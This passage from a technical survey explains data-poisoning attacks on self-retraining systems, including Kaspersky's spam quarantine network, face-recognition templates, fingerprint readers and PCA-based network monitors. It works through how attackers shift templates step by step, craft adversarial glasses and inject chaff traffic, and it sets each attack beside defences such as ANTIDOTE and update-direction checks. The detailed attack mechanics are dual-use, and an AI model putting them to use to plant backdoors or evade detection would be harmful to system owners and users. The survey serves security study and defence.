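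Getting the poison into the training data would be harder than designing it. The researchers put it there directly, but a real attacker would have to reach customers who share their data, get the right verdict from the filter and hope that Kaspersky selected those messages for training. If one message in ten reached the training data, the attacker would have to send a million messages to plant 100,000 poisoned examples. A spammer with a botnet could still send that many, but not the 50 million needed for the attack without a timestamp.

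The header attack probably starts to work somewhere between 1% and 5%, and the release-date attack may need less than 0.1%, the lowest level tested. Both figures come from one company's test on its private data, with one chosen victim, so a different sender or mail program could give quite different results. Kaspersky has written about poisoning since then but has not published a follow-up experiment on DeepQuarantine. In the 2022 article, Benkovich advises companies to know where their training data comes from and to use varied sources. In a December 2024 post about hidden functions in AI models, Kaspersky uses the attempts on Gmail as an example of poisoning a spam filter.

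Kaspersky's warning that a poisoned model could cut off correspondence between the victim and Kaspersky's customers seems overstated, because the system only delays mail. Kaspersky says on its support forum that the default delay is 50 minutes and that administrators can release messages early or turn the feature off. After the delay, the victim's mail still arrives unless one of the newer rules matches it. The delay would usually be a nuisance, though a company could lose a contract if its bid arrived after the deadline.

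The US patent also covers a version in which the damage could be much worse. If the network gives a message a high enough score, the system sends it straight to the spam store and adds the message's signature to the database of known spam. A poisoned network would block the victim's mail outright. The new signatures could also cause the ordinary filters to label similar mail as spam, and those labels would go into the next round of training.

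## Face recognition that updates its stored template

A face recognition system that updates itself usually labels new images itself, whereas Kaspersky's quarantine network takes its labels from another program. If the system matches a new image to the user, it may store that image as another example of the user's face, so anyone who can stand in front of the camera can try to add one. In most of the research, the attacker wants the system to accept them as a particular user, the victim, which makes this a targeted integrity attack.

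### Enrolment, matching and the two thresholds

A user enrols by showing their face to the camera. The system converts each image into a list of numbers, usually with a neural network that the manufacturer has trained on other people's faces. Apple, for example, used over a billion images to develop the networks behind Face ID, which unlocks iPhones. A well-trained network produces similar lists for images of the same person and very different lists for images of different people. The system stores the user's lists, or their average, as the template. Later updates change the template but not the network, so retraining here means a small adjustment to one user's stored data.

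To check a new image, the system measures its distance d from the template. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012), in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, convert the distance into a score,

s = 1 / (1 + d),

which is 1 for a perfect match and falls toward 0 as the distance grows. The system lets the person in if s is at least t, the acceptance threshold. It also adds the image to the template if s is at least θ, the update threshold. With t = 0.4 and θ = 0.5, it accepts any face within a distance of 1.5 but learns only from those within 1.

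*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2020) reports that current systems generally use the same threshold to accept a user and to update the template, because this helps them keep up with changes in the user's appearance. A stricter threshold for updates is meant to keep doubtful matches out of the template.

A system can prepare for some changes in a user's appearance at enrolment, for example by asking the user to turn their head, but not for aging or a new beard. Even short gaps between photographs cause recognition errors. Biggio and colleagues photographed people with a webcam in two sessions about two weeks apart, varying the lighting and facial expressions. When they set their simple system to accept about 1% of impostors, it recognized several of the real users less than half the time.

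### Face ID's update rule and the role of the passcode

Apple's *Facial matching security* describes two ways Face ID can update its stored data. After a successful match, Face ID may keep the new mathematical representation of the face, if the quality is good enough, and use it for a limited number of further matches before discarding it. If a match fails but comes close, and the user enters the passcode immediately afterwards, Face ID takes another capture and adds it to the enrolled data. It discards this addition after a limited number of matches or when the user stops matching against it.

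After a successful match, Face ID labels the face as the user's based only on its own match decision. After a near miss, it relies on the passcode, which lets it learn from larger changes in appearance. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* gives shaving off a full beard as an example.

Lovisotto and colleagues say that Microsoft's Windows Hello, which signs people in to their computers, requires a PIN or password before any template update. This rule prevents a stranger at the camera from changing the template, however good the match. Microsoft's *Windows Hello common issues and troubleshooting tips* recommends a new scan when users start or stop wearing glasses or change their facial hair, and an "Improve Recognition" option adds another template. Users have to notice that recognition has become worse and start an update themselves, which is why Lovisotto and colleagues consider automatic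 updates more convenient.

A passcode protects the template only from people who don't know the passcode. MacRumors' *Face ID Appears to Fail at Telling Apart Brothers Who Aren't Twins* (2017) reported on two videos from November 2017 that appeared to show a brother or half-brother of an iPhone X's owner unlocking the phone. BGR's *Video Of Face ID Failing To Tell Brothers Apart Is Actually Misleading* describes a follow-up in which two brothers explained that Face ID had rejected the second brother at first, and that he had then entered the passcode several times. Each entry labelled his face as the owner's, and the phone gradually learned to accept him.

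The brothers had poisoned the template without any technical knowledge. An attacker who knows the passcode can already open the phone, so would gain little at first. But if the owner later changed the passcode, the altered template might still let a relative or former partner in, at least until Face ID discarded the added data.

Face ID also makes it hard for strangers to submit images. It checks depth, which a printed photo lacks, and runs a separate neural network trained to detect masks and other fakes. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* puts the chance that a random person could unlock the owner's phone below one in a million and says the phone requires the passcode after five failed matches. The chance is higher for the owner's twin or a sibling who looks like the owner.

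### How small steps move an average

An attacker who looks nothing like the victim cannot add their own face directly, because it would fail the update test. Biggio and colleagues showed how to get around this by moving the template gradually, using a calculation that other researchers first made for network monitors. This attack needs much simpler mathematics than the one on support vector machines that Biggio also worked on that year.

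Suppose the template is the average of n images. The system learns from a new image if its score is at least θ, which is the same as saying that it lies within a distance

r = 1/θ − 1

of the current average. (The formulas printed in the paper divide by θ where they should divide by r, apparently by mistake, since the same paper gives the distance correctly.) When the system accepts an image x, it calculates

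new average = old average + (x − old average) / n.

The average therefore moves by at most r/n at a time. To move it as far as possible, the attacker submits an image exactly r away from the current average, in the direction of their own face. The average moves a little, the region of acceptable images moves with it, and the attacker can submit another image slightly further along. If the attacker's face is at a distance D from the original template, replacing the template completely takes about

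D ÷ (r/n) = nD/r images.

This assumes that n stays fixed, so that every new image has the same weight and the influence of older ones fades. A system can instead keep everything it has ever accepted. Then n grows by one with each image, and the steps shrink to r/(n + 1), r/(n + 2) and so on. After m images, the average has moved by

r × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + m)],

which is less than r × ln((n + m)/n). Setting this limit equal to D and solving for m shows that the attacker needs at least

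n(exp(D/r) − 1) images.

For a template that starts with ten images, the two rules compare as follows:

| Distance to cover (D/r) | Images needed, n fixed | Images needed, n growing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | at least 18 |
| 2 | 20 | at least 64 |
| 3 | 30 | at least 191 |

The growing average is much harder to replace, but it adapts more slowly to the real user. After several years of images, a new beard would hardly affect it. Biggio and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between adapting to change and resisting poisoning.

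The table overstates the protection, though, because the attacker can get in before replacing the template completely. In the earlier example, the system learns from images within a distance of 1 and accepts faces within 1.5. If the attacker's face is 2 away, the template only has to move 0.5 before the system accepts that face. This takes five images with n fixed at ten and seven with n growing. The growing average slows the attacker much more over a long distance than over this short one, which matters most to the attacker.

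### The 2012 test and its 2013 follow-up

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on 40 people with 60 webcam images each. Their system used principal component analysis, an older technique that describes each face as a mixture of a limited number of standard patterns. For each person, they used ten images to build the template, ten to set the thresholds and the remaining 40 for testing. In the images used to set the thresholds, the update threshold excluded every impostor, while the acceptance threshold let in 1% of them.

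The threat model was a white-box attacker who knew the features, the victim's template, the update rule and both thresholds. This attacker would compute each image in the sequence, print it and hold it up to the camera while claiming to be the victim. The aim was to get the system to accept the attacker's own face, so that no more printed images were necessary.

The researchers simulated every combination of attacker and victim, 1,560 pairs in total. With n fixed at ten, most attacks replaced the template completely after 10 to 20 images. That suggests that most attackers' faces were between r and 2r away from the victim's template. The false acceptance rate, which here is the share of the attacker's ordinary images that the system accepted as the victim, rose much sooner:

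| Poisoned images accepted | Attacker's images accepted as the victim |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | about 1% |
| 5 | 10–20% |
| 10 | near 50% for most victims |

After five poisoned images, the system still recognized the victims about as often as before, so they would have had little reason for suspicion. After ten, it recognized most of them much less often and accepted the attackers more readily than the real users. When n grew, replacing the template completely took far longer, but false acceptance still rose significantly within a few images. Starting with five enrolled images instead of ten halved the number of poisoned images needed, as the formulas predict.

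The update threshold was so strict that, without an attack, most users' templates never changed during the test. Updating therefore made the system vulnerable to poisoning and gave it almost no benefit.

The test also left out the victim's own logins, which could undo some of the damage. In the example with n fixed at ten and r = 1, each poisoned image moves the template by 0.1, and each genuine image moves it a tenth of the way back. If the victim logs in four times for every poisoned image, and every login updates the template, the template stays within 0.3 of its starting point, short of the 0.5 the attacker needs. Frequent logins could therefore stop this attack, but probably not in the system that Biggio and colleagues tested, because it rejected most of the genuine images that would have pulled the template back.

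In a follow-up, *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates*, Biggio, Didaci and colleagues (2013) showed that the attack could also succeed when the system stored several templates per user, when it compared faces by other methods, and when the attacker knew less. Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013), in *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack*, summarize a version in which the attacker does not know the template but has a similar picture of the victim, perhaps from a social network. In their example, this attacker needed 14 fake faces to replace a template made from five images, more than an attacker with full knowledge needed. The victim also lost access quickly, a side effect that storing several templates can reduce.

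This attacker knew less than the one in 2012 but still had an unlikely advantage. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that the researchers searched all the available test images for the picture closest to the victim's template. A real attacker would need many pictures of the victim and could not tell which was closest without seeing the template.

They also question the use of printed faces. If a system accepts a sheet of paper, the attacker can print a photo of the victim and get in immediately, so there seems to be no reason to poison the template. The attacker might, however, want to hold up a fake only a few times, while nobody is watching, and later walk past a guard with an uncovered face. But the objection is strong for a phone, where only the owner is likely to be watching.

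### Coloured glasses and one photograph of the victim

Face recognition had moved to deep neural networks by the time Lovisotto and colleagues designed their attack. Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues had already shown in *Fishy Faces* (2018) that a single crafted image could undermine a classifier built on one such network, FaceNet. Their attack assumed that the attacker could put the image directly into the training data. Lovisotto and colleagues wanted an attack that worked entirely through the camera.

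Their attacker has one photograph of the victim and wears glasses with frames coloured to change the list of numbers the network computes from the attacker's face, moving it closer to the victim's. The system accepts the disguised face and adds it to the victim's template. The attacker repeats this with glasses that disguise the face less each time, until the system accepts it without glasses. The researchers call the result a biometric backdoor, although the trigger is the attacker's normal appearance.

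A program finds the colours by calculating how changing each part of the frames would move the face in the network's feature space. It starts with glasses that leave the attacker recognizable as themselves, then adjusts the colours step by step to move the face toward the victim's, saving each intermediate design. The program favours smooth patterns in printable colours that work across many photos of the attacker, because real cameras and small head movements tend to spoil an exact pattern.

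The researchers call this a white-box attack because the attacker knows the network, the type of matching rule and how the system updates. The attacker still does not know the stored template or exactly where the boundary around it lies. A design too close to the attacker's own face will fail, and repeated failures may lock the device. To estimate which designs will pass, the attacker first runs the attack on other people's photos and records how similar to the victim a design has to be. Lovisotto and colleagues made this estimate from only ten pairs of people, yet the system accepted designs chosen this way about 80% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of five failures in a row would be about 0.03%, so a limit of five failures would rarely stop this attacker.

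They tested the attack on 1,000 attacker–victim pairs drawn from 400 people in a public photo collection. The template started with ten images, and the system kept every new image it accepted. They counted an attack as successful when the system accepted at least half of the attacker's photos without glasses. These are the success rates with FaceNet for three matching rules:

| How the system matches a face | After 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts |
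| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to the average stored image | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| Distance to the nearest stored image | 40% | 93% | 95% |
| One-class support vector machine | 6% | 35% | 81% |

The third rule draws a boundary around the stored images. With two other networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, the attack's success rate after ten attempts ranged from 85% to 100%. The researchers also tried giving recent images more weight, as a system might to keep up with a changing face. This made the attack faster against the rule that uses the average, and its success rate with FaceNet reached 95%. The lowest success rate in any test was 71%, against a support vector machine weighted this way.

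The geometry of the 2012 attack helps explain why matching against the nearest image is risky. A poisoned image moves an average of n images by only r/n. But a system that compares new faces with each stored image separately will accept everything within r of a poisoned image, however many genuine images it has stored. The attacker can therefore cross a gap in two or three steps when crossing it would take 20 steps with an average.

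This attack also leaves the victim's images in the template, so the system keeps recognizing the victim almost as well as before. The earlier attacks replaced the template, and a victim who could no longer log in might enrol again and unknowingly remove the poison. Keeping all the old images slows the attacker but makes the attack harder to notice.

Lovisotto and colleagues drew the glasses frames on existing photos instead of building them and testing them in front of a camera. This captures some variation in pose but not the effects of printing or of a particular sensor. They expect a physical attack to need careful preparation, because the attacker has to control the position of the face more precisely than in ordinary impersonation. The tested networks also used normal colour photos, while Face ID uses depth and infrared images, in which coloured frames might look quite different.

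The researchers chose to keep every accepted image partly because they thought this was close to how Face ID works. But Apple now says that Face ID discards the added data after a limited number of matches, so a backdoor might disappear unless the attacker kept renewing it. Apple doesn't say whether this temporary data can help a later face qualify to be added. If every new face must resemble the original enrolment, an attacker cannot use one accepted image to get the next one accepted, but the system also cannot keep up with a face that slowly changes a great deal.

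### When the attacker does not know the network

For a black-box version of the attack, Lovisotto and colleagues designed the glasses on one network, the surrogate, and tested them on another. Average success after ten attempts fell to around 15%, and individual combinations ranged from 5% to 30%. The attack usually failed even when both networks had the same design. It succeeded for 22–27% of pairs when FaceNet was the surrogate for a copy trained on different photos, and for 9–14% when the roles were reversed.

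Most failures happened at the start. For 85% of pairs, the target never accepted any of the glasses. For only 2%, it accepted some but still rejected the attacker's bare face after ten attempts. Once the attacker got a first image into the template, the attack nearly always worked.

The 15% figure may be too high for an attacker who starts with no access at all. The researchers designed the glasses without the target network, but they used the target to adjust their estimate of which designs would pass. An outsider would need a similar device for these trial runs. However, the researchers expect glasses designed to fool several networks at once to transfer better, as others have found with disguises intended for a single login.

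Xiong and colleagues claim that attackers know less at retraining. In these results the missing knowledge did matter, but not knowing the network hindered the attacker much more than not knowing the template. One photo and some data about other people largely made up for the missing template, while a surrogate was a poor replacement for the network. A phone's template is private to its owner, but every phone of the same model may use the same network, so an attacker who extracted it from one phone could use it to prepare attacks on many others.

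### Checking the direction of updates

An early defence measures how far the template has moved. Russu (2017) describes it in a doctoral thesis, *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, and calls it template sanitization. The system compares the current average with the one from k updates earlier. If the distance between them exceeds a set limit, the system restores the older average and can also alert an administrator.

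The method relies on poisoned updates all moving the template in the same direction, while ordinary variations in a face should partly cancel out. Nine equal steps in one direction move the template nine step lengths from its starting point, but nine steps in unrelated directions typically move it only about three. A limit between three and nine step lengths would separate poisoned updates from ordinary variation. Both the limit and the number of updates must suit the user, and an attacker who takes smaller steps can stay below the limit for longer.

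Lovisotto and colleagues object that real changes in appearance can also have a consistent direction. When they plotted photos of a man with and without a moustache, the photos with the moustache formed a separate group. A user who grows a moustache might therefore move the template quickly toward that group, and the system would treat the change as an attack.

Their own defence ignores distance and compares the directions of consecutive updates. If u₁ and u₂ are the differences between the template's average and two consecutive new images, the system calculates

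cos φ = (u₁ · u₂) / (|u₁| |u₂|).

The result is 1 if both images lie in exactly the same direction from the average and 0 if the directions are at right angles. Poisoned images should give results close to 1 because they all lie toward the attacker's face. If the result exceeds a chosen threshold, the system removes the suspicious images from the template.

To find out how often this would block honest users, the researchers tested it on more than 1.1 million legitimate updates, grouped by the kind of change in appearance. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system misses poisoned updates as often as it flags legitimate ones:

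| Change in the user's appearance | FaceNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pose | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Age | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Facial hair | 7.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Glasses | 14.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
| All of these | 7.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% |

Glasses, especially sunglasses, cause the most false alarms because they change every photo in much the same way. The researchers suggest that sunglasses were also less common in the networks' training photos, so the networks had not learned to ignore them.

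This defence detected more than 99% of attacks by the second poisoned image, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's ordinary photos. A false alarm does little harm by comparison. If a user unlocks a phone 40 times a day and the defence wrongly discards 7.7% of the updates, the remaining 37 or so can still keep the template current. False alarms affect people who have just started wearing glasses more, because their templates most need to change.

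The test was easier than real use in at least one important way, because it compared poisoned images with each other in an unbroken sequence. A phone's owner would probably unlock it many times between an attacker's attempts, so each poisoned image would come next to genuine ones, and comparing only consecutive updates could miss the pattern. A system could instead compare each update with all the recent ones, but this would create more chances for a false alarm.

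The defence also needs two poisoned images to compare. Lovisotto and colleagues report detailed results only for the system that matches against the average, where one image almost never lets the attacker in. With the nearest-image rule, one attempt was enough for about 40% of pairs on FaceNet and 61% on VGG16. The defence might still catch such an attacker at the first login without glasses, if the system stored that face too, but the attacker would already have unlocked the phone.

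The researchers did not test an attacker who knew about the defence and varied the direction in which the poisoned images shifted the template. Such an attacker would have to move the template along a longer path to the same end point and so submit more images, which would at least increase the risk of being noticed. Requiring a PIN before each update would stop all of these attacks unless the attacker knew the PIN.

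### Fingerprints, leaked templates and poisoned networks

Fingerprint readers can have the same weakness. Apple's Touch ID, for example, keeps adding to its map of a user's fingerprint as it recognizes new overlapping areas. In *LOPA*, Xue, He and colleagues (2020) attacked a fingerprint system that updated its own templates. Unlike most face attacks, theirs aimed to make the system reject the real user. They made small geometric changes to the victim's stored pattern of minutiae, the points where ridges end or divide, and submitted the altered patterns as new fingerprints. As the template drifted, the average rate at which the system accepted genuine users fell by 42.86%.

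Shifting the stored template until the system no longer recognizes the victim is a targeted availability attack. It should require less movement than impersonation, because the template does not have to match anyone else. However, the attacker starts from the victim's template, which is much harder to get than a photo of someone's face.

In *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) recovered face templates almost exactly by observing only whether each login succeeded or failed. Face images generated from these templates passed the system more than 98% of the time. The attack requires submitting enough artificial templates directly to the matching program. A phone that accepts input only from its own camera and stops after five failures should prevent this. A remote service without such limits could give an attacker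 the knowledge that Biggio and colleagues assumed in 2012, though an attacker who already has a face image that passes might not need to poison anything.

Other recent studies examine poisoning of the networks that all users share. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes an attack on software that distinguishes a live face from a photo or mask. The attacker adds images with a secret pattern to the training data, and the trained detector then accepts fakes that carry the pattern. *From Detection to Correction* (2025), which proposes a defence against backdoors in face recognition, gives an example in which subtle makeup is the trigger. Both attacks poison the system during training, so an ordinary user at the camera could not carry them out. A backdoor in the spoofing detector could still make template poisoning easier, since that detector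 keeps printed faces from reaching the update rule.

### People who alter their own photographs

Sometimes the person supplying the poison is trying to avoid recognition. Companies collect photos from the web to build face recognition systems, and tools such as Fawkes and LowKey let people make barely visible changes to their pictures before posting them. A system that trains on the altered pictures should learn misleading features and fail to recognize the person in a normal photo. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You from Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021), this worked at first, raising one model's error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%. But a company can keep the pictures it has copied and change its model later, when the user can no longer alter those copies. When the researchers trained the model on examples of altered photos, which anyone could make with the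 public tools, its error rate for protected users was no higher than for everyone else. Waiting for newer models also worked. An updated version of Fawkes completely defeated the model it was designed against but failed against MagFace, a model published a month before the update, and neither tool fooled a system the researchers built on CLIP, an image model that OpenAI had released in January 2021. People who had already posted pictures altered with the original Fawkes could not recover their protection by switching to the update. When half of a person's pictures came from each version, the model that the update had defeated had an error rate of only 6%. Even one unaltered picture online could greatly weaken the protection, and many people had posted some before these tools existed.

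## Network monitors that refit themselves to traffic

The method of moving a face template in small steps came from research on network monitors, programs that watch traffic for worms, break-ins and floods of junk data. Normal traffic changes with the time of day and the software people use, so operators refit these monitors regularly. They usually select the next training set using the monitor's own classifications, and an attacker can spread poisoned traffic over many rounds of retraining.

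### Worm detectors that wrote their own blocking rules

In the mid-2000s, researchers built systems that learned to recognize new worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) and wrote rules to block them. One of these, Autograph, suspected computers of being infected if they scanned the network for other machines. It then searched their traffic for patterns and blocked anything that matched. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes an "allergy" attack on Autograph by Chung and Mok. The attacker scans the network to look infected, then sends packets that imitate legitimate requests for a service, so Autograph learns to block the real requests. As with Kaspersky's quarantine network, the attacker uses one kind of evidence to get the label and another to choose what the system learns from it.

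Polygraph learned to recognize worms that change their code with each copy. In 2006 Newsome and colleagues published a set of attacks on it called Paragraph. One of Polygraph's learning methods produced signatures that required several features at once. In the "red herring" attack, early copies of a worm carry features it does not need. If the worm needs features A and B but its early copies also contain X, Polygraph may learn to require all three, and later copies can escape detection by dropping X. This is clean-label poisoning, because the early copies are correctly labeled as worms.

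Polygraph's other method scored each feature separately, much as SpamBayes scores words. Here the attacker added features of normal traffic to worm samples, and Polygraph began blocking normal traffic that had those features.

### A monitor that learns what normal traffic looks like

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, attacked a monitor that learns from ordinary traffic without labels, whereas Autograph and Polygraph learned from suspicious traffic. They published a fuller study in 2009 as ANTIDOTE, also the name of their defence. Nelson reports the study's results in the 2010 thesis that also covers SpamBayes.

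The monitor, which Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed in 2004, is meant to detect denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a victim with traffic. It runs on a backbone, the part of a network that carries traffic between cities. A flow is all the traffic that enters the backbone at one point and leaves at another. The monitor measures only the total volume on each link, not the individual flows, so a flood on one flow can be hard to notice among the other traffic.

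Link volumes tend to rise and fall together, however, so a few patterns describe most of their variation. The monitor finds these patterns with principal component analysis (PCA), which the 2012 face recognition system also used. PCA first finds the direction in which the measurements vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. For Abilene, a US research backbone with 54 link measurements, four directions were enough.

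For each new set of link volumes x, the monitor calculates

e = |(x − c) − p|²,

where c is the average set of volumes and p is the part of x − c that lies along the main directions. If e exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. A flood adds traffic only to the links along one flow, a combination that rarely occurs in normal traffic, so e is usually large.

### Adding traffic to tilt the main directions

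The attacker wants to send a flood across the network without setting off an alarm, which makes this a targeted integrity attack. They control some customers' computers or a router at one entry point. In the week before the flood, they add junk traffic, called chaff, to the same flow. They cannot delay or remove anyone else's traffic.

PCA chooses directions by how much the traffic varies, so the attacker tries to make the flow's volume vary more. Suppose normal traffic varies mainly in one direction, with a standard deviation of 10, and the attacker's flow lies at right angles to it, with a standard deviation of 1. Chaff that rises and falls with the main traffic, at half the size of each swing, tilts the fitted direction about 27 degrees toward the flow. This lowers e for a later flood by about 20%. With chaff twice the size of each swing, the tilt is about 63 degrees and e falls by about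 80%.

Timing matters in this example. Random chaff with a standard deviation of 5 would add as much variation as the half-size chaff, but PCA would still find the old direction, because traffic would vary most along it. An attacker can get the timing roughly right by watching the link at their own entry point. The "Add-More-If-Bigger" method sends chaff only when that link is busier than a set level, usually its average, and sends more the busier it gets.

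The researchers measured the attack by how much it increased average traffic on the links along the poisoned flow. The poisoning rate used for spam filters does not fit this attack, because a spammer adds whole messages to the training set, while every five-minute reading of a link combines the attacker's traffic with everyone else's.

### What one week of poisoning achieved

The researchers used real Abilene traffic from August 2004. They fitted the monitor to one week and simulated a flood in every five-minute period of the next, on each of the network's 144 flows in turn. That makes about 290,000 simulated floods for each test. These are the results when chaff raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%:

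| What the attacker knew about traffic | Floods missed |
| --- | --- |
| No poisoning | 3.67% |
| Current volume at their own entry point | 28% |
| Volume on every link, including future volumes | 38% |

An attacker who knew nothing about the traffic and added chaff at random did worse than either. The early 2008 results were similar. Adding 4% more traffic raised the share of missed floods from 4% to 8%, and adding 10% raised it to 24%.

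The researchers included the attacker who knew future traffic only to find the limit of the method, since nobody could know that. Xiong and colleagues' claim that attackers know less at retraining may well be true of the attacker who watched a single link, but that attacker fell only ten percentage points short of the limit. The attacker did need to know how the monitor worked, but its design was public. In the researchers' simplified version of the problem, even the all-knowing attacker did best by adding chaff only to the flow they planned to flood, so controlling the rest of the network would have helped little.

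With 20% more traffic, the monitor was little better than guessing, whatever the alarm threshold. Rubinstein and colleagues also found that using more main directions did not help.

### The boiling frog method

The attacker had to increase traffic by about 18% to hide half of all floods after one week of poisoning, a jump an operator might notice. The researchers therefore tried spreading the attack over several weeks. They called this the "Boiling Frog" attack, after the folk tale of a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it boils.

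The monitor refits every week to the previous week's traffic, after discarding any five-minute periods that it flagged as abnormal. The attacker starts with a little chaff and sends more each week. Here are the results beside the one-week attack, with the total increase worked out from the weekly rate:

| Growth in traffic on the attacked links | Length of attack | Total increase | Floods missed |
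| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18% at once | 1 week | 18% | 50% |
| 15% a week | 3 weeks | 52% | over 70% |
| 5% a week | 3 weeks | 16% | 50% |
| 2% a week | 10 weeks | 22% | over 50% |

The gradual attack needs almost as much extra traffic as the 18% jump that Nelson says it matched. The 2008 paper makes clear that traffic grew by 5% from each week to the next, although Nelson's description of a 5% increase "spread across three weeks" could be read as 5% in total. If the links carried 100 units before the attack, they carry about 110 in its second week and 116 in its third. The advantage is that no single week stands out. The monitor compares the 116 with the 110 because it no longer has the earlier weeks.

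Training on chaff also makes the monitor accept more chaff later. Last week's chaff has already tilted the main directions toward the attacker's flow, so this week's slightly larger amount lies mostly along them and produces a small e. The monitor accepts it as normal and trains on it, which tilts the directions a little further. When the chaff grew by 5% a week or less, the monitor discarded only about 5% of it. At 15% a week, the monitor discarded much more at first, but after about a month it was so badly poisoned that it discarded no more than at the slower rates.

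Unlike the one-week test, the multi-week tests used simulated traffic that followed the same pattern every week. Real Abilene traffic changed so much that the monitor often performed poorly from one week to the next even without an attack. The researchers argue that steady traffic is the easiest case for the monitor, so the attack should work in practice too. That is plausible, but the number of weeks the attack takes probably depends on the traffic. An operator whose monitor performs that poorly might also retrain it differently or stop relying on it.

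### Replacing variance with a measure that resists outliers

ANTIDOTE keeps the same basic design but uses a different measure of variation, the median absolute deviation, to find the directions in which traffic varies most. This is the median distance of the readings from their median.

Suppose five readings are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Their standard deviation is 1.6 and their median absolute deviation is 1. If an attacker raises the last reading to 50, the standard deviation rises to 18.1 but the median absolute deviation stays at 1. An attacker has to alter about half the readings to push the median absolute deviation as far as they like.

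ANTIDOTE also centres the data with a kind of median instead of the average. It sets the alarm threshold using medians and a distribution that allows for more extreme values than the normal curve. The old threshold rule would have caused too many false alarms with the new directions.

On clean traffic, ANTIDOTE was nearly as accurate as the original monitor. Under one-week poisoning, it missed about half as many floods as the original, regardless of how much chaff (junk traffic) the attacker added. When chaff increased traffic by 10%, ANTIDOTE did better on most of the 144 flows. The original did slightly better on a few, but both were excellent on those.

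ANTIDOTE also made the gradual attack much less effective. With traffic growing 1% or 2% a week, it still missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks. At 5% and 15% a week, the share of missed floods rose for a few weeks and then fell, because ANTIDOTE began to detect the chaff and exclude it from training. It discarded more as the fast attack went on, unlike the original monitor, which discarded less.

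The comparison probably favours ANTIDOTE, because the researchers designed their strongest attack for the original monitor. The all-knowing attacker did worst of the three against ANTIDOTE because, Nelson explains, its chaff was not optimized for the new method. Random chaff still worked about as well as before, because it shifts roughly half the readings by the same amount, leaving two groups that are hard to tell apart. An attacker who designed chaff for ANTIDOTE might do better than the three tested.

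### Why genuine traffic can stop a gradual attack

Some network monitors use a simpler model. They represent each piece of traffic, such as a request to a web server, as a point and raise an alarm if the point is too far from the average, which is the same rule the averaged face template uses. They share the template's weakness if their memory has a fixed size and the attacker supplies all the new data.

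Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, tried to slow the attack by changing which old point the monitor forgets when it learns a new one. Forgetting the point closest to the new one keeps the remaining points varied, but in simulations with 100 initial points and 500 attack points, the average still moved steadily toward the target. It moved faster when each point had more features, and with enough features this rule was less secure than simple averaging.

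Genuine traffic makes much more difference, as a user's own logins can for a face template. Let ν be the attacker's share of the new points, n the size of the monitor's memory, and D the distance the average has moved toward the attack, measured in radii. Each attack point moves the average forward by 1/n. Genuine points still centre on the original average, so each one pulls it back by D/n on average. The expected change per point is therefore

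[ν − (1 − ν)D] / n.

The attacker's push always has the same strength, but the pull from genuine traffic grows as the average moves away. If one point in ten comes from the attacker, each push of 1/n meets nine pulls of D/n, and the two balance when D is 1/9. In general, the average stops at

D = ν / (1 − ν).

Continuing the attack after that gains nothing. With a memory of 1,000 points and a 10% share, the average covers nine-tenths of the possible distance within about 2,600 points. A larger memory slows the attack but does not change the limit.

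To hide an attack, the attacker has to bring it within one radius of the average, so this limit also determines which attacks they can hide:

| Attacker's share of new points | Farthest the average moves | Farthest attack they can hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.05 radii | 1.05 radii from the original average |
| 10% | 0.11 radii | 1.11 radii |
| 15% | 0.18 radii | 1.18 radii |
| 50% | 1 radius | 2 radii |

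An attacker who controls 5% to 15% of the traffic can therefore hide only attacks that were already close to the boundary. Hiding one at 1.5 radii would require controlling a third of the traffic. These figures are averages, and a lucky run of attack points could briefly move the monitor further, especially if its memory is small.

The calculation also assumes that the monitor accepts all genuine traffic. As the average moves, the monitor may start rejecting genuine points on the far side, which weakens the pull back toward the original average. Kloft and Laskov therefore studied a second safeguard: the operator stops the monitor from learning when false alarms exceed a set rate. They conclude that such limits can make poisoning arbitrarily difficult. Their experiments with real web traffic and real attacks closely matched the calculated bounds.

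These limits hold even if the attacker knows the model exactly. Kloft and Laskov assume such knowledge throughout the attack, because someone who can listen to the same traffic can train nearly the same model. This is another exception to Xiong and colleagues' rule, since an attacker who acts at retraining can know almost everything about the monitor and still make little progress.

The limit would not have protected the Abilene monitor, though. An attacker at an entry point can add chaff to as many of the week's readings as they like, so the operator cannot assume that a fixed share of them is clean. The attacker can also increase the amount of chaff each week, up to the capacity of the links.

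## Malware classifiers retrained on newly submitted files

An antivirus company has to gather its training files from many places, and outsiders can contribute to most of them. Researchers who study attacks through these sources usually imagine an attacker who submits harmless programs containing a hidden mark. The company correctly labels the programs benign and retrains its classifier on them, and the classifier then lets through malware with the same mark.

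### How a stranger's file gets into the training set

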